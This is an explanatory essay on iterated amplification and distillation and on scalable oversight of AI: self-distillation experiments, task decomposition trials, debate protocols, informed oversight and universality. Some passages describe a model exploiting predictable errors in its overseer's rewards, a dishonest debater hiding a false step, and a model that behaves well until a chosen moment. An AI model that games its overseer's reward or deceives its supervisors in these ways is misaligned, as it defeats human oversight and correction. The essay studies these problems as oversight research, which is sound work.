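If this works, M[1] is better than M[0] while using the same compute per answer, and its long reasoning starts from better first guesses. Ord cites AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept. He calls the process a plausible path to recursive self-improvement, but says it is not at all clear that it would work for language models. The gains might level off quickly, or each model might need many more parameters than the last to learn what the amplified system can do. Each round might also take too long, the process might need too many rounds, or it might work only in fields such as mathematics and programming.

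Ord's essay is about governance and doesn't address whether the model's intentions would persist through the rounds. He suggests that the most important effect may be that transformative AI arrives sooner, and warns that outsiders might not be able to tell. A company could take a model through many rounds without releasing it, and the EU AI Act requires oversight of models above its training threshold only once a company deploys them. The public and regulators might then see nothing until a far more capable model appeared. He therefore favours requiring companies to disclose their current capabilities and their immediate plans for increasing them.

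### Two forms from 2022

Language models were already learning from amplified versions of themselves before Ord wrote. In 2022 Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, whose first stage has the same two steps. Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's private messages, and the model's draft explains how. The model then criticises the draft using a written principle, such as not helping anyone violate another person's privacy, and rewrites it. It can repeat this several times. The developers then fine-tune a model on the final versions so that it learns to answer that way on its first attempt.

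People write the principles, but nobody has to check how the model applies them to a particular draft. A second stage uses reinforcement learning, with an AI judging which of two answers better fits the principles. That stage is close to approval-based amplification with the human removed.

STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced the same year, relies on an answer key instead of principles. The model writes out its reasoning for a set of problems, trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeats the process. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as distillation in which the teacher and student are the same model, and notes that it works best where answers are easy to check. Because only the final answer is checked, the model also trains on faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

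In *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) analyse why such a loop can keep going. A model that solves 20% of its problems contributes 20% of its attempts to the next round's training data, so improving to 40% doubles that data. They also explain why the improvement eventually levels off, and prove that under certain conditions moving from easy problems to hard ones gives better guarantees than training on a fixed mixture.

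### Deep Cogito's models

The startup Deep Cogito has gone furthest in using the name IDA for a commercial training method. Two former Google employees founded it in 2024, and in April 2025 it released five models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, built on Llama and Qwen models. *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) describes a loop in which the model uses more computation to reach a better solution, then distils the process into its own parameters. A footnote compares the amplification to step-by-step reasoning, verifying answers and sampling several responses. The company used the method for all kinds of tasks, including those without checkable answers, and reported that a small team had developed the models in about 75 days.

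Four more models followed in July, the largest with 671 billion parameters. According to Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025), training for the three smaller models mainly aimed to improve their answers without visible reasoning. The largest also received feedback on its reasoning, to encourage it to reach answers more directly. The company says that this model matches the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1 with reasoning chains 60% shorter. It also says that all eight model sizes together cost under $3.5 million, including data from people and models and over a thousand training experiments.

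VentureBeat's *Deep Cogito goes big releasing 4 new open source hybrid reasoning models* compared that cost with the $100 million or more that some of OpenAI's leading models reportedly required. The two figures measure different things, because Deep Cogito started from models that other companies had already paid to pre-train. Successful distillation should produce the shorter reasoning chains, but feedback that discourages wandering could also produce them. Deep Cogito published no comparison that separates the two explanations, and VentureBeat relied on the company's internal benchmarks.

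The next release came in November. Deep Cogito's *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025) again emphasises short reasoning and credits process supervision (feedback on individual reasoning steps). In a company chart reproduced in The Decoder's *The "best open-weight LLM from a US company" is a finetuned Deepseek*, the model used an average of 4,894 tokens per benchmark question, compared with 9,178 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The announcement doesn't mention IDA, but the following August, when v2.1 remained Deep Cogito's newest model, SiliconANGLE's *Deep Cogito raises $43M to develop self-improving AI models* (2026) still named IDA as the company's training technique.

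Anyone can download the models, but the company has not released what is needed to reproduce them. The European Open Source AI Index's *Cogito* page, which covers v2.1 and misidentifies the company as Snowflake, lists no available post-training data, training code or peer-reviewed paper. The announcements also omit how many rounds the models went through, how much each round added, what the human data was for, and how the system recognises a better answer when there is no test for one. Without these details, it is impossible to tell how much of the models' performance comes from the loop.

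Deep Cogito calls IDA an "alignment strategy" in its first announcement and in the model card for *cogito-v1-preview-qwen-14B*. Neither document reports an alignment evaluation, nor do the company's two later announcements. The reported results are for capabilities such as mathematics, coding, general knowledge and tool use. The company may be using "alignment" loosely, as is common in the industry, to cover any training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. It says in the v2 announcement that superintelligence will require reliable ways to supervise systems much smarter than humans, but it presents no test of such a method.

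*SAGE-32B* (Jha, Paudel and colleagues, 2026) also uses the abbreviation IDA, but for training in which a model learns largely from a DeepSeek teacher, which is closer to ordinary distillation.

### Amplification without distillation

Deep Cogito's announcements don't show how much the amplification step achieves by itself. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, without changing its weights. On 500 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, one attempt solved 67.0%. With eight attempts per task, at least one was correct on 79.0%. A system of AI critics and pairwise comparisons, without access to the hidden tests, picked a correct attempt on 76.4%, which is 78% of the possible gain over a single attempt.

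The experiment separates producing a good answer from recognising one. More attempts help with the first but not necessarily the second. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with a simple case. Suppose there are M possible actions, all good except one, and the model picks among them at random. If M is large, almost every attempt is good, but no number of attempts reveals which action is bad. That information has to come from somewhere else, such as a test, a proof checker or a judge who knows something about the task.

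Even a weak judge can be enough. If it prefers the good answer in a pair with probability ½ + σ, and its votes are independent, the chance that a majority of r votes picks the bad one is at most

e^(−2rσ²)

If each vote is right 60% of the time (σ = 0.1), 300 votes bring the chance of error below 0.3%. Giving the judge better information also makes it more accurate. In a test on another model's attempts, letting the judge see the code repository raised σ from 0.04 to 0.09 and the share of tasks solved from 67.0% to 69.6%.

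The same mathematics implies that more votes make the results worse when σ is negative. If a model consistently prefers a certain kind of bad answer, adding votes makes it more likely to choose one. Sunkaraneni and colleagues found cases where a judge whose preferences didn't track correctness made the results worse than no selection at all.

More attempts also can't produce an answer that the model has no chance of generating. Going from eight attempts to sixteen raised the share of tasks with a correct attempt only from 79.0% to 79.2%. Solving more of the rest probably requires a different source of attempts. Distillation could provide this by changing the model, if training on the problems it can solve also helps with those it can't.

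### How much self-distillation gains

*Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) tests whether a model can teach itself from questions alone, without answers, tools or a stronger teacher. The model writes eight solutions to each question and checks each solution in three ways. It guesses the question from the solution and compares the guess with the original, looks for errors of fact and logic, and judges whether the answer is correct. It repeats every check five times, and a solution becomes training data only if it passes all of them.

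The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on two mathematics competitions. The amplified system uses the same checks to choose an answer at test time.

| System | Calls per question | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 59.3% | 39.3% |
| Amplified original model | up to 168 | 68.0% | 45.3% |
| Distilled model | 1 | 69.3% | 46.0% |

The distilled model did at least as well as the amplified one and took a tiny fraction of the compute to run, unlike AlphaGo Zero's network, which stayed far behind the full program. With a larger model, the amplified system did better than the distilled one on one competition and worse on the other. These results are good evidence that one round of distillation can preserve most of what this kind of amplification adds. The four-billion-parameter model gained an average of 8.4 points in mathematics,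 5.6 in science and 4.2 in coding; the larger figures in the abstract are sums over two benchmarks. Lee and Liang did not test whether a second round would add more.

The gains depended on how well the solutions were checked. When the only check was the model's own judgment of whether each solution was correct, the average gain in mathematics fell from 8.4 to 4.9 points. Training on unchecked code made its coding worse. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) reports instead that training on unchecked code raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench from 42.4% to 55.3%. The two experiments used different models and training recipes, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict.

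Another family of methods amplifies the model by showing it something extra, such as a worked solution or an error message. As *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) explains, the same model acts as student and teacher. The student writes an answer y to question x, and training reduces

Σₜ KL( M(· | x, y before t) ‖ M(· | x, c, y before t) )

where c is the extra information and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At each token t, the student's prediction moves towards the one the model would make if it could also see c.

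Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, retested two such methods and found that much of their reported success disappears. The original coding experiment for one of them, SDPO, had trained and tested on the same problems, hiding only some of the test cases. When Adhinarta and colleagues kept the test problems separate, SDPO lowered the scores of three models by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised them by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6. SDPO had improved performance mainly on the problems used in training. Training with SDPO on one science subject also lowered average accuracy in other areas by 7 to 17 points.

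Their results for the other method, OPSD, bear directly on Ord's third step. OPSD trains a model in its non-reasoning mode to match the same model in reasoning mode with a worked solution in view. The worked solution proved unnecessary. The eight-billion-parameter model's average accuracy without reasoning mode rose from 19.3% to 33.1% when the teacher was given the right solution, and to 44.6% when it was given none. The student learned to reason even with reasoning mode off. Across the Qwen models, answers became 2.7 to 5.8 times longer, and students often emitted the marker that ends a block of reasoning. The improvement is real, but Ord describes a new model that reaches the answer without the intermediate steps. Deep Cogito says it has achieved something closer to that, but its recipe is not available for the same kind of test.

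*ReSAIL* (2026) found that repeating self-distillation over multiple rounds in a simulated household environment did not guarantee continued improvement, and proposed selecting more carefully which steps the model learns from. Whether repetition also changes the model's goals is a separate question.

### Who decides what is better

In Christiano's scheme, a human, or a model that imitates one, decides what the next model learns from. The automatic variants put something else in that position:

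| Method | How it amplifies the model | What decides which outputs to learn from |
|---|---|---|
| IDA in 2018 | Subquestions | A human, or a model of the human's decisions |
| Constitutional AI, first stage | Critique and revision | The model, applying principles that people wrote |
| STaR | Written reasoning | An answer key |
| Lee and Liang | Eight attempts per question | The model's own checks |
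| SDPO and OPSD | Extra information, and in OPSD reasoning mode | The model's predictions with that help |
| Cogito | Reasoning, verification and several samples | Undisclosed |

An answer key, test or proof gives the loop the independent signal that AlphaGo Zero had and IDA lacked. A failed test keeps a faulty program out of the training data however confident the model is, whereas nothing could catch a wrong subanswer in the permutation example. But tests cover only what their designers thought to include, and learning from whatever passes them is a form of training on outcomes, which IDA was meant to avoid. Tests can show that a model's code runs, but not whether the model understood what the user wanted or is being honest about what the code does.

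Without such a check, the model has to judge its own outputs. Lee and Liang show that this can raise accuracy but warn that it can also reinforce systematic mistakes. Deep Cogito presents its method as a way to get past the limits of an overseer's intelligence. Christiano had the same aim, but he proposed strengthening the overseer rather than removing it.

Removing the human overseer, H, strengthens the argument for competitiveness, because nobody has to collect thousands of transcripts of people splitting questions and the loop can run as fast as the computers allow. But most of the alignment argument depended on H. Cotra's induction starts with a human who is aligned with their own values. Without H, the induction starts with a language model, M[0], so the final model would be only as trustworthy as M[0] even if every later step preserved alignment perfectly.

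Hubinger's case for HCH doesn't apply here either, because it depends on the limit containing only people. The automatic loop also stops changing when M = Amp(M), but this means only that further reasoning, search or checking doesn't alter the model's answers. A model with a consistent mistake or bad aim could meet that condition as easily as a good one.

One of Christiano's original hopes still applies: that amplification might preserve alignment if it resembled giving a well-meaning agent more time to think. Longer reasoning fits that description better than tree search does. But M[0] must already be well-meaning, and neither a benchmark score nor a proof checker can establish that. Constitutional AI directly trains the model to be well-meaning, though the model still decides what the principles mean in each case.

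## Whether hard tasks can be broken into small ones

The automatic loops mostly amplify a model by letting it reason for longer or try again. Christiano originally planned for the human, H, to divide each problem among copies of the current model, M. In the 2018 toy tasks, a short program divided the problems using rules that were correct by design, but nobody can give H such rules for most real problems.

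Christiano and colleagues use the example of choosing between two designs for a public transport system. A quick judgement may be poor, and it takes about ten years to see how a design works out. H could instead ask copies of M to compare the designs' usefulness and costs and to look for risks. The copy working on costs could ask other copies about construction, maintenance and disruption. H then weighs the replies, which involves value judgements, such as which risks are acceptable.

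### How much splitting has to achieve

The assumption that this works has a weak form and a strong form. Let q be the average quality of a system's answers to the questions it will face. The weak form is

q(Amp(M)) > q(M)

where Amp(M) is H working with copies of M. The helpers only have to improve the answer at all. In the strong form, enough rounds of amplification and distillation eventually reach any task that some system could solve. Cotra's condition that some humans can amplify without limit is close to this.

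The weak form can hold in every round while the strong form fails. If the first round raises a score by 10 points and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20 points. Losses in distillation matter too. If amplification multiplies ability by 1 + g and distillation then loses a fraction d, the model improves only if

(1 + g)(1 − d) > 1

With a gain of 10%, losing 5% still leaves the model 4.5% better after each round, but losing 10% makes it 1% worse.

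Christiano and colleagues think the weak form is likely to hold, because copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than a team of people. The gain can be small relative to the number of copies, and the copies can work one after another, so it doesn't matter if a task is hard to do in parallel. Every copy is trained only to solve the problem it receives, so H doesn't have to manage office politics or conflicting preferences.

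Factored cognition also requires the subtasks to be self-contained, as *Solving Math Problems by Relay* explains. Someone should be able to solve part of a hard physics problem without having seen the problem, or even knowing that it is about physics. Most human teams don't work like this, because their members know what they are working on. Small subtasks are desirable partly because training data on what a person does in ten minutes is far easier to collect than data on what they do in ten years.

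### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought tested the idea on people before language models were good enough to use instead. Its app Mosaic made participants work through a tree of questions and answers. Ought (2018) also started a project called Relay to find out which strategies people would develop if they didn't have to use that structure. From September to November 2018, players took ten-minute turns at programming problems, each passing their notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work.

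The groups solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. A former player described opening ten-page documents that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the document took the whole ten minutes. The player made the most progress when someone had already set out a job that didn't require understanding the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test of whether a number is prime for a problem about prime numbers. Finding bugs was harder to separate out, because it often required understanding both the problem and the program.

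The weak form of the assumption can hold even if a relay is slower than one person, because the relevant comparison is with one person who has only ten minutes rather than all day. A relay that solves a problem too long for a single turn would support the weak form. But one critic heard from a participant that the notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one player would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn. If so, the successes came more from that player's skill than from the division of labour.

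One of the organisers drew no conclusion about factored cognition, because the difficulty could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software. The length of the turns may also have mattered. Before anyone had played, another researcher predicted that a relay would need more than 50 times as long as one person to solve a particular hard problem, or about 1,500 players. The same researcher thought problems that take one person 45 minutes were much more feasible, and later said that 30-minute turns would have been more promising.

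### Judging an argument one step at a time

H also has to know which of the model's answers to trust. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge an argument together if each of them sees only one step. The experiment worked as follows:

1. An expert reads a film review by Roger Ebert and writes a claim about it. The expert must be at least 90% sure that the claim is true, or at least 90% sure that it is false.
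2. The expert supports the claim, whether or not it is true, with subclaims and short quotes from the review.
3. Another expert adds quotes meant to undermine each step.
4. Judges who haven't read the review each rate how well a single step holds up. At least four judges rate every step, and if their combined rating for any step is too low, the whole claim counts as false.

Ought analysed 49 such arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. The judges accepted 10 of the true claims and only one of the false ones, so they were right 69% of the time. People who saw the claims without any argument did no better than chance. With a simpler version that had quotes but no subclaims, judges were right 65% of the time, and the difference is too small to show that the subclaims helped.

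These figures are optimistic because Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data. Other reasonable cut-offs gave accuracies of 59% and 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps and tended to believe claims, including false ones.

Some of the mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", but meant that they were immature adults. Hints about their age were scattered through the review, and no short quote could correct the impression. In another case, the subclaims established that a reviewer was excited to see a film spread despite a ban in China. The main claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had spread, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The judges missed the difference,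 and the opposing expert couldn't point it out using only quotes.

Ought hoped that larger trees would help by making each step simpler. But a rule that rejects an argument if any step is weak becomes stricter as the number of steps grows. The arguments with subclaims averaged 4.2 steps. If judges independently accept each valid step 90% of the time, they accept about 64% of valid arguments of that length, but only 12% of those with 20 steps. Larger trees would therefore help only if the simpler steps made judges much more reliable.

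The experiment also tested only half of what H has to do. An expert who had read the whole review had already split the argument, so the judges only had to check the pieces.

### The comparison with human organisations

Some critics think everyday experience already answers the question. One compares HCH to an infinite bureaucracy. This critic thinks real bureaucracies work badly, even though most people in them are decent and trying to help, because good coordination and clean boundaries between jobs are scarce.

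The critic gives the example of a business owner who needs a contract and a lawyer who knows the law but not what the owner wants. An owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually write a much better one than the two could together. A product designer working with an engineer has the same problem. People have had centuries, and strong financial reasons, to find a general solution, and haven't found one. The critic accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide work well. But IDA needs nearly every important problem to divide well, because a single subproblem that doesn't can ruin the result.

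One reply is that the copies in HCH share the same goals. Economists trace most of the inefficiency in organisations to conflicting interests, so removing the conflicts might solve most of the problem. The critic answered that startups of about 20 people still have plenty of trouble coordinating, even though colleagues largely want the same thing. Another participant in the discussion described a shared house early in the Covid pandemic, where the residents spent hours each week negotiating rules about risk. They then agreed that each person would do as they liked and pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. The residents already trusted each other to be honest, but the price gave them an easy way to see how much their choices affected everyone else.

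A better reply is that IDA's methods need to be worked out only once. A company has to train each new employee, but in IDA one model fills every position, so teaching a good protocol to a million copies takes no more work than teaching it to ten. The critic accepted this point, but said it should be more central to the proposals and that researchers should test it on people.

The two sides also disagree about whether size helps. If each person asks two subquestions, 100 rounds of IDA approximate an organisation of about 2¹⁰⁰ people, which might be able to use strategies that no real organisation can. The critic replied that bureaucracies generally get worse as they grow, and that nobody has given a good reason to expect the trend to reverse at enormous sizes.

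Another critic, drawing on years in engineering teams, argued that people working on a hard task need shared context. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but only by explaining things to each other until they understand much of the same material. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail. For example, the best way to fix a problem with a laser is sometimes to change an algorithm in another part of the device, which someone who sees only the laser won't think of.

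None of this counts strongly against the weak form. Even the critic who compared HCH to a bureaucracy expected a small team of copies of themselves to do much better than a single copy. The disagreement is about whether the gains continue through many levels when each person knows very little about the whole task.

### Language models that divide their work

Summarising a book is a natural test because most of the work can be split by chapter. In 2021 Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books. They used a fixed rule to cut each book into sections. The model summarised every section, then combined groups of summaries into shorter ones until a single summary of the book remained. People gave feedback on one step at a time, so they could judge a summary of other summaries without having read the book.

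People who had read the books then rated the final summaries on a seven-point scale. About 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, roughly the average for summaries written by people, and another 15% scored 5. The summaries usually covered important events but often left out significant details or missed the broader context. The experiment showed that people could train a model on a task too long for them to check directly. It is weaker evidence about harder problems, since the rule for splitting a book is obvious. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes this kind of method as one for tasks that are easy to decompose.

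When there is no obvious rule for splitting a task, people can improve a split by trial and error. Reppert and colleagues at Ought began with simple language-model programs, looked for the step that failed and repaired it, for example by dividing it further. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo used in a medical trial, from 53% to 70% at assessing whether participants had followed their treatment, and from 38% to 69% at answering questions about research papers on language processing. Some of the repairs gave a step more context or had the model reason at greater length, so splitting doesn't explain all of the gains. People also had to find the weak steps, so they had to be able to recognise a wrong answer.

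In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) have the model split the task itself. The system stores a long input outside the model, as a variable in a programming environment. The model at first receives only basic information, such as the input's length and opening words. It then writes code to inspect parts of the input, and this code can call other models on as many pieces as necessary. At depth 0, the model can write code but can't call other models. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths, the models it calls can also call others.

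The table shows scores out of 100 for GPT-5, a 2025 model, with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the helper.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a collection of computer code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Questions whose answers are spread over several of 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Classifying almost every entry in a long list and combining the results | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
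| Comparing almost every pair of entries in a list | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |

Splitting the task made little difference on the 1,000 documents, which together were too long for GPT-5 to read at once. Nearly all of the gain came from keeping the text outside the model and searching it with code. An ordinary coding agent that kept the documents in a file scored 94.0, slightly higher than the recursive method.

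The comparison of pairs is much better evidence for splitting. Its inputs fit easily into GPT-5's memory, but the model scored close to zero alone and improved with every level of helpers. But this task had only 20 questions, and on the code questions the third level lowered the score. The task also suits the method unusually well, because the helpers can classify each entry separately and a short program can combine the results. It is hard because there is a lot of work, though no single step requires much insight.

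Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of a much larger model using this method. The training raised its scores by a median of 28%, although the examples came from unrelated subjects. This suggests that skill at dividing long inputs can carry over from one subject to another. The small model's task resembled that of H′ in the 2018 experiments, which learned to predict how H would split questions. There were no further rounds, so the experiment didn't test the strong form.

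### When the pieces lose the purpose

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had both people and a model work on the subtasks. GPT-5-mini divided each question into nearly nine subtasks on average, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. It passed the subtasks it was least sure of, about 20% of the total, to members of the public. The model then combined all the answers into one.

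Compared with people working without help, this raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on factual questions that require searching, 25 on reading comprehension and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. It lowered accuracy by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. It made no difference on three sets of questions about deception.

All of these results come from a small sample of 191 questions across eight datasets, and Xu and colleagues tested delegation only on questions where the model had little confidence. The gain in reading comprehension is also weak evidence of people's contribution, because the model passed them only 0.5% of the subtasks there. The participants were not experts, which may partly explain the poor result in science.

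The failure on deception is more interesting because the splitting seems to have caused it. When the question was whether an AI in a conversation about gardening was behaving suspiciously, the model produced subtasks about gardening, so even correct answers to all of them would not have addressed the question. Zhu's imagined YouTube team made a similar mistake when it counted every view three times, because it didn't know what the view count was for.

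In a later observational study of 416 raters, Shi and colleagues tried to correct this by having the model state the overall goal and then explain how each subtask contributed to it. This didn't fully solve the problem. On unsafe plans, people's accuracy was 89.7% when they worked alone and 84.9% with the subtasks, although they did better on safe plans. On questions about different cultures, the model also filled in 96% of the subtasks in advance, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

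Yin and colleagues divide the judgement itself according to expertise. For a multiple-choice question about a diagnosis, they would ask a randomly chosen specialist whether the answer is the disease in their own field. A cardiologist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what is wrong with the patient. If there are K options and a model avoids the option that the specialist ruled out a fraction p of the time, its estimated accuracy is

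(K − 1)p − (K − 2)

With four options, a model that avoids the excluded answer 90% of the time is right about 70% of the time. Matching the precision of ordinary labels would take almost four times as many of these weaker labels. Each specialist sees the whole case, so this division preserves the task's purpose. But it requires a fixed list of answers, each belonging to one expert's field, which few open-ended problems have.

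### A false step that nobody can find

Even when a task is split well, the work may contain an error nobody can locate. Barnes and Christiano described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in debates between people. A dishonest debater presents a long argument for a false conclusion. The opponent knows that at least one step is wrong, but neither side can say which.

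Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. She divides all the possible smaller factors into a million ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Her opponent, Bob, can quickly show with a standard test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. In an ordinary debate he has to challenge one range, and he has a one-in-a-million chance of picking the right one.

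Here Bob could show the judge his test, but on a hard question in physics, his reason for doubting the conclusion might be an intuition that he can't explain. The judge could reject every argument that might contain an undiscovered error, but that would also rule out long arguments that are correct.

The problem affects IDA even without dishonesty. Suppose H asks M about each of a million ranges separately and M, unable to find a factor, answers "no" every time. M is wrong about only one range, but H wrongly concludes that the number is prime. Training for approval makes this worse, because it can reward a model for finding arguments whose errors H can't locate.

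Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a solution for debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The two sides have different jobs:

1. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice challenges one of his estimates as too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge.

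Bob no longer has to find the false step. In the example, he can give each range a 99.9999% chance of containing no factor. If Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, she can't tell which estimate to challenge. Bob also doesn't have to accept her conclusion, because if a million independent subclaims each have that probability, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%.

The main result is that, under certain stability assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as the opponent uses. Roughly, an argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't change the conclusion much. Alice's argument is unstable, because lowering each probability from 100% to 99.9999% takes the conclusion from certain to doubtful. It would be just as unstable if the number were prime, so an honest Alice would then need a different argument,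 such as a short mathematical certificate that the number is prime.

The protocol therefore protects the judge from some false claims, but its guarantee doesn't cover true claims that have only fragile arguments. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. A conclusion that rests on many independent pieces of evidence might have one, but a long proof or computer program often depends on every step being right.

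The result is most useful to IDA where debate already supplies the training signal, as in Hubinger's hybrid of amplification and debate. It doesn't directly cover imitative amplification, where no opponent has a reason to challenge M's answers. H could still borrow part of the method by asking M for probabilities instead of plain answers, so that a million small doubts add up to a large one. But the prover still has to find a way to divide the problem, and the theorem gives no reason to think every hard task can be divided.

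## Knowledge the overseer cannot reach by asking subquestions

Dividing a problem well doesn't help if the answer depends on something that nobody in the tree knows. Suppose developers train a model, M, on ten million lung scans, each labeled with whether the patient developed a certain disease within five years. M learns to predict the disease much better than any doctor, partly from a faint texture at the base of the lungs that no textbook describes. A doctor, H, has to judge M's advice that a patient who looks healthy should start a risky treatment.

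H can ask subquestions about the patient's age, smoking and visible scarring. The people who answer know medicine, but none of them has seen the ten million scans. A different person in the tree could examine each scan, and others could combine the reports. But they would have to do this again whenever a question depended on the data, and someone would still have to notice the texture and put it into words. Hubinger's proofs about what HCH can compute don't help, because they concern problems fully stated in advance. H also can't learn about the texture from a helper trained by imitative amplification, because that helper only learns to reproduce the tree's answers.

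### Informed oversight

Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes the general problem in terms of an overseer, B, who rewards an agent, A, for an output y. B cares about U(y), how good y really is, but has to base the reward on an estimate, B(y). A does best by trying to maximize U(y) if it can't predict any error in the estimate, but training rewards it for exploiting any error it can predict. This can happen even if B is smarter than A. For example, a forger knows that a painting is a copy, while a far more knowledgeable critic may never have seen the original.

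In the scan example, H has two bad options. If H rewards only advice that H can justify, M learns to ignore the texture, and a competitor who trains directly on outcomes will have a better product. If H trusts advice that H can't justify, M learns that it can recommend whatever sounds convincing. Christiano therefore considers informed oversight a necessary part of IDA. H needs to know the relevant facts that M knows, but doesn't have to understand everything M does.

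H could also rely on M's track record, since H can ask as a subquestion whether M's past predictions came true. The record is reasonable evidence for most models, but not for one that behaves well only until a chosen moment, because until then its record looks the same as an honest model's.

### Universality

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define when an overseer knows enough. A is now a system that answers questions, such as HCH, and C is any computation, such as the whole process of training M and running it on a new scan.

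A's beliefs are whatever A says in reply to questions. C may not use language, so its beliefs are whatever a reasonable method of interpretation would attribute to it. For example, if we assume a chess program is trying to win, its moves may imply that it expects Black to win a certain line, but if we assume it is trying to play like a human, the same moves imply something else. A has to be better informed than C under every reasonable interpretation.

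To compare the two, let 𝔼¹[X] be A's estimate of some quantity X, 𝔼² the corresponding estimates attributed to C, and 𝔼 our own. From our point of view, A dominates C if

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of estimates. In other words, whatever we find out about both sets, we still trust A's. Suppose A gives a patient a 30% chance of falling ill and M gives 80%. If we would still say 30% after hearing both figures, A passes this test. If we would say 60%, we think M has noticed something that A missed.

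A more complicated C may need a more powerful overseer, so Christiano lets A's resources grow with C's, ideally staying only slightly larger. He calls A "ascription universal" if it dominates every C when its resources can grow this way.

A can't pass by ignoring methods it doesn't understand. If a program has predicted millions of past cases correctly, we expect it to be right about new ones, so A has to recover what the program found.

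#### Why it would make the overseer safe to rely on

Suppose M learns to choose treatments that A rates highly, and it recommends surgery over a drug because it predicts that A will rate surgery higher. If A dominates M, we trust A's rating even after taking M's beliefs into account, so we should expect surgery to be better. The argument also covers deception. If M recommends a drug because it has information about a hidden harm, A has that information too and gives the drug a low rating.

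This guarantee covers only what we should expect, so an assumption of M's that A considers silly may still happen to be right. Christiano couldn't require A to be more accurate about everything, because even learning a true fact makes some estimates worse. He thinks the weaker guarantee is enough, since people worry about AI because they have reasons to expect harm, and universality would remove one of those reasons. If developers choose M from a huge number of candidates, one of them may have stumbled on a flaw in A, so A has to dominate the whole selection process as well as the winner.

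#### Why it remains unproved

Christiano offers no proof that HCH is universal, and he presents his definition of universality as preliminary. It is vaguest about what counts as a reasonable interpretation. The equation also fails whenever we know something that A doesn't. One reader's example is a random number we have just thought of, which A has no way to estimate correctly. For the same reason, a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from Paul's point of view unless he believes she knows everything he does. Low-bandwidth overseers have the same problem because they can't use everything we know.

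Christiano considers several kinds of program that HCH would have to dominate, each selected for predicting well. The easiest deduces its predictions from axioms. HCH can check that the axioms explain the past data, conclude that they are probably true and repeat the deductions. A program that simulates a room atom by atom is harder, because HCH has to work out which atoms make up Alice before it can answer questions about her. In the hardest case, the program fills a large table with numbers by solving an optimisation problem and reads its prediction from one cell. The other cells may contain accurate beliefs about the world, but nothing indicates what their numbers refer to.

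HCH would have to search for an interpretation under which all the numbers make sense. M's network is more like the table than the axioms. Christiano hoped that finding such an interpretation would not be much harder than finding the program, but he called his discussion of this very speculative. He also doubted that any practical version of HCH or debate would be universal without some additional mechanism, even if the ideal version were.

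### Could the tree match Ramanujan?

In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Zhu raises a doubt based on Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician who produced nearly 3,900 results, often in sudden flashes of insight that he couldn't explain. He once heard a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where the numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to the right. The task was to find n and x, given that n is between 50 and 500. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction, a kind of nested expression, that solved the whole class of problems. He said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction and had then asked himself which one.

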